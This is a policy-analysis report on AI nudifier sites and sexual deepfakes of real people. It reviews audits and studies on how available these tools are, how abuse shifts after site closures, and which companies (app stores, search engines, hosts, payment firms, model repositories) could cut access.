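On 2 December 2026, the day the EU ban began to apply, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026), published in Indicator.

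The two reporters tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photo to avoid undressing a real person. No site rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. At least two sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. The sites' main safeguard seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent.

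The synthetic photo didn't show a real person, so the test couldn't establish that a site had broken the ban. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators either inspect how the sites process photos or set up a legal way to test the sites with real images that people donate. Their audit also took place on the ban's first morning, which was too early to judge the ban's effect.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 nudify sites, which together averaged about 40 million unique visitors a month. A typical image cost between 10 and 50 US cents. Of the 163 sites that seemed reachable from Britain, only two verified that users were adults.

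People with a good home computer can avoid websites by downloading a general image model and a small add-on file, called a LoRA, that teaches the model to copy a particular person. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, most of them LoRAs, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Making one took as few as 20 photos and about 15 minutes. They examined about 2,100 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face more closely and found that 96% depicted women.

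Downloads are a poor measure of abuse, because a fan can make a harmless portrait with the same file an abuser uses. About 15% of the Civitai models were tagged "sexy" and very few were tagged "nude", but the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to omit such tags.

For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others for sexual pictures. They identified 24,105 AI-made images and videos of real people, about 56% of which showed people who were not celebrities. Current tools often need only one photo, so abusers can now target people with few pictures online. Detection software attributed 42% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 67% of the videos to Wan, another open model.

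### Why ease still matters

Much of the January surge in sexualized images from Grok was probably new abuse, not abuse that had moved from nudifier sites, which had existed for years before Grok's image editor. Grok's public replies let people humiliate a woman in front of her followers, which nudifier sites couldn't do.

ISD counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most came between the end of December and 11 January. The monthly count fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. The technical limits began only on 14 January, so the paywall or fading interest must explain part of the fall. ISD counted only public requests, so its figures don't show how many people switched to Grok's app or to a nudifier.

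A lack of skill also limits abuse, even when the files are free. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from another 4chan board, where members shared step-by-step guides and LoRAs of 141 famous women. Software found 17,702 requests for someone else to make a picture, and only 62 (0.4%) received one. The software probably missed some replies, and some of the people who asked may have later paid a nudifier. But people who could easily follow the guides would have had little reason to ask.

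Some of them did learn to make such images. Of 71 named users who began posting them during the study, 40 had previously exchanged messages with people who taught others how to make them. A gate that relies on the images being hard to make therefore weakens as guides improve.

Cost also affects what people make. Cui and colleagues note that making a video through one commercial service costs about 17 times as much as making an image, and that running a video model at home requires a much better graphics card. In their collection, images outnumbered videos by about two to one. This fits the view that some abusers settle for what is cheap, though it doesn't prove that price caused the difference.

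### What happened after closures

MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in early May 2025. CBS News reported that the closure came days after Congress passed the Take It Down Act, but a connection between the two is unconfirmed. The site announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether activity then rose on three other sites. For each deepfake section, they combined data from the same site's other pornographic sections to estimate what would have happened without the law and the closure. The table shows how much actual activity differed from that estimate over the next 23 weeks.

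| Section | Average difference in weekly posts | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes on Website A | +737 | Yes |
| AI-generated images on Website B | +103 | Yes |
| Fakes on Website B | +17 | No |
| Celebrities on Website B | −65 | No |
| Requests on 4chan | +3,294 | Yes, but with few sections to compare |

They conclude that the law and the closure mostly moved activity instead of reducing it. But growing interest in AI tools probably contributed more to the increases than former MrDeepFakes users did. MrDeepFakes had recorded 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and the rise on Website A alone was more than five times MrDeepFakes' average. Its former users can hardly have produced all of that, even if they had become more active in the site's last years. Activity on Website A had also begun to climb in March, before the closure.

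Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study is good evidence that closing MrDeepFakes, a large site, didn't stop the growth of deepfakes elsewhere. They couldn't measure what share of its users moved to the other sites, because they didn't follow individual users.

Users don't always move to a rival. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found no significant shift to a competing forum after the disruption of Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment. Users quickly gathered on Kiwi Farms' Telegram channels, then returned when the forum came back. The finding may reflect loyalty to one community, so it may apply less to people who want a particular kind of picture.

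Civitai removed models of real people in May 2025. Medeiros and colleagues found a brief rise that July and August in 4chan posts mentioning LoRAs and similar resources, which may reflect displacement from Civitai. Their data begin in June, so they couldn't compare posts from before and after the removal. One user complained that they couldn't find models of two famous women, so the removal caused at least some inconvenience.

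Lawsuits have closed nudifiers too. Indicator's *San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* reports that, according to City Attorney David Chiu, 11 of the sites his office first pursued had shut down, at least in California. But visits to ten leading sites rose 4% in the six months to October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. One of them, Clothoff, received more than twice as many visits as its earlier monthly average. It may have gained users from closed rivals, but the traffic figures can't show where its visitors came from.

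The share of abusers who move to another tool when blocked probably varies a great deal by type. People who join a deepfake forum have already looked for a tool and will look for another, but a pupil who acts on a dare may not. In an invented example, casual abusers account for 90,000 of 100,000 blocked uses and 20% of them move, while committed abusers account for the other 10,000 and 90% of them move. The gate still prevents 73,000 uses. However, committed abusers now account for a third of the remaining abuse, and many of them will use tools that keep no records.

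### Where else access can be cut

A nudifier depends on other companies to find customers, stay online and collect money. These companies differ in how well they can tell a dedicated abuse service from a general image editor.

| Company | What it can examine | Can it tell the two apart? |
|---|---|---|
| App store | The listing, the advertising and the app itself | Usually, if staff test the app |
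| Search engine | The words on a page, and court orders | Yes, for pages that offer undressing and for seized sites |
| Advertising platform | The advert | Yes, if the advert shows what the tool does |
| Host | The public website, and complaints | Yes, if the site advertises undressing |
| Payment firm | The seller's account and description | Only if the seller is honest or somebody investigates |
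| Model repository | Names, tags, sample images and the file | Often for add-ons, rarely for general models |

On 2 December 2026 the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission asked whether they had assessed the risk of gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The requests are not findings that a company broke the law.

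The Commission says app stores are often the main way people get these apps. ISD easily found nudifiers in both stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. A listing can still mislead a store. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* describes a face-swapping app that Google had rated as suitable for everyone. Its adverts on Meta put the actress Sydney Sweeney's face into a sexual scene, so anyone who compared them with the listing could have seen the app's purpose. Google removed the app and two others after Indicator contacted it.

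Removing apps doesn't block access to websites. ISD found that 52.5% of visits to the ten largest sites were direct, 25% came from unpaid search results, 16% from links on other sites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display adverts. Direct visitors type the address or use a bookmark, so many have probably visited before. Search engines can therefore do more to keep newcomers away than to stop regular users.

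Shultz and colleagues at Agora Digital found that search results can outlast the sites they link to. In late September 2026, Google searches for the names of ten members of the European Parliament still returned results from CFAKE, a deepfake site that authorities had seized in June. The wider audit linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including about one in six of the women, although only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result from a site once authorities seize it. Honest users would lose nothing, because a court or prosecutor has already decided what the site is.

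A *host* can take a whole site offline, as the closure of MrDeepFakes suggests, but the operator may find another host. In late 2025, five of ten leading nudifiers used Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to websites, and six let users sign in with a Google account. Companies like these can easily recognise a home page that offers to undress women, but a general editor with weak filters is much harder to identify because its home page looks like any other editor's.

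*Payment firms* have trouble blocking these sales because sellers disguise the payments. ISD detected software from Square on 39 of the 181 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, but did not check whether the payments worked. When it followed payments on 28 sites, it found card buttons that led to cryptocurrency services. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy through Apple's or Google's app store and spend inside Telegram. One site recruited people to accept money through their personal accounts. Even a successful payment block would not stop people from getting the free images that many sites offer.

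Shultz and colleagues would require app stores, payment firms, web hosts and the companies that register web addresses to check the services they support. They also propose following a British model that makes companies liable for failing to prevent abuse. These duties could reach small sites abroad through the large companies they depend on. But a payment firm that can't distinguish a nudifier from a photo editor might drop both. A duty to act on clear signs, such as adverts or repeated complaints, would affect fewer honest sellers than a duty to guess how every customer's product will be used.

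Model repositories have an easier task with files that copy a named person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that repositories require evidence of that person's consent before hosting such a file. This would let an actress publish a model of herself but stop a stranger from publishing one without her consent. However, uploaders can hide what a file does. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) cites a study that flagged 33,804 of 221,304 files on Civitai as targeting real people, and notes that repositories still rely heavily on uploaders' descriptions.

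Checking files before publication would prevent more copying than deleting them later. Cui and colleagues found that nearly all the sexual models shared on the 4chan board they studied came through one archive site. Of those models, 63% had been deleted at least once from the platform that first hosted them, but people could still download them.

General models are much harder for a repository to police. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that none of the techniques for generating or editing images is inherently malicious. A repository can remove a file named after an actress and tagged as pornography, but people who restyle holiday photos and people who run nudifiers can download the same copy of Qwen or Stable Diffusion.
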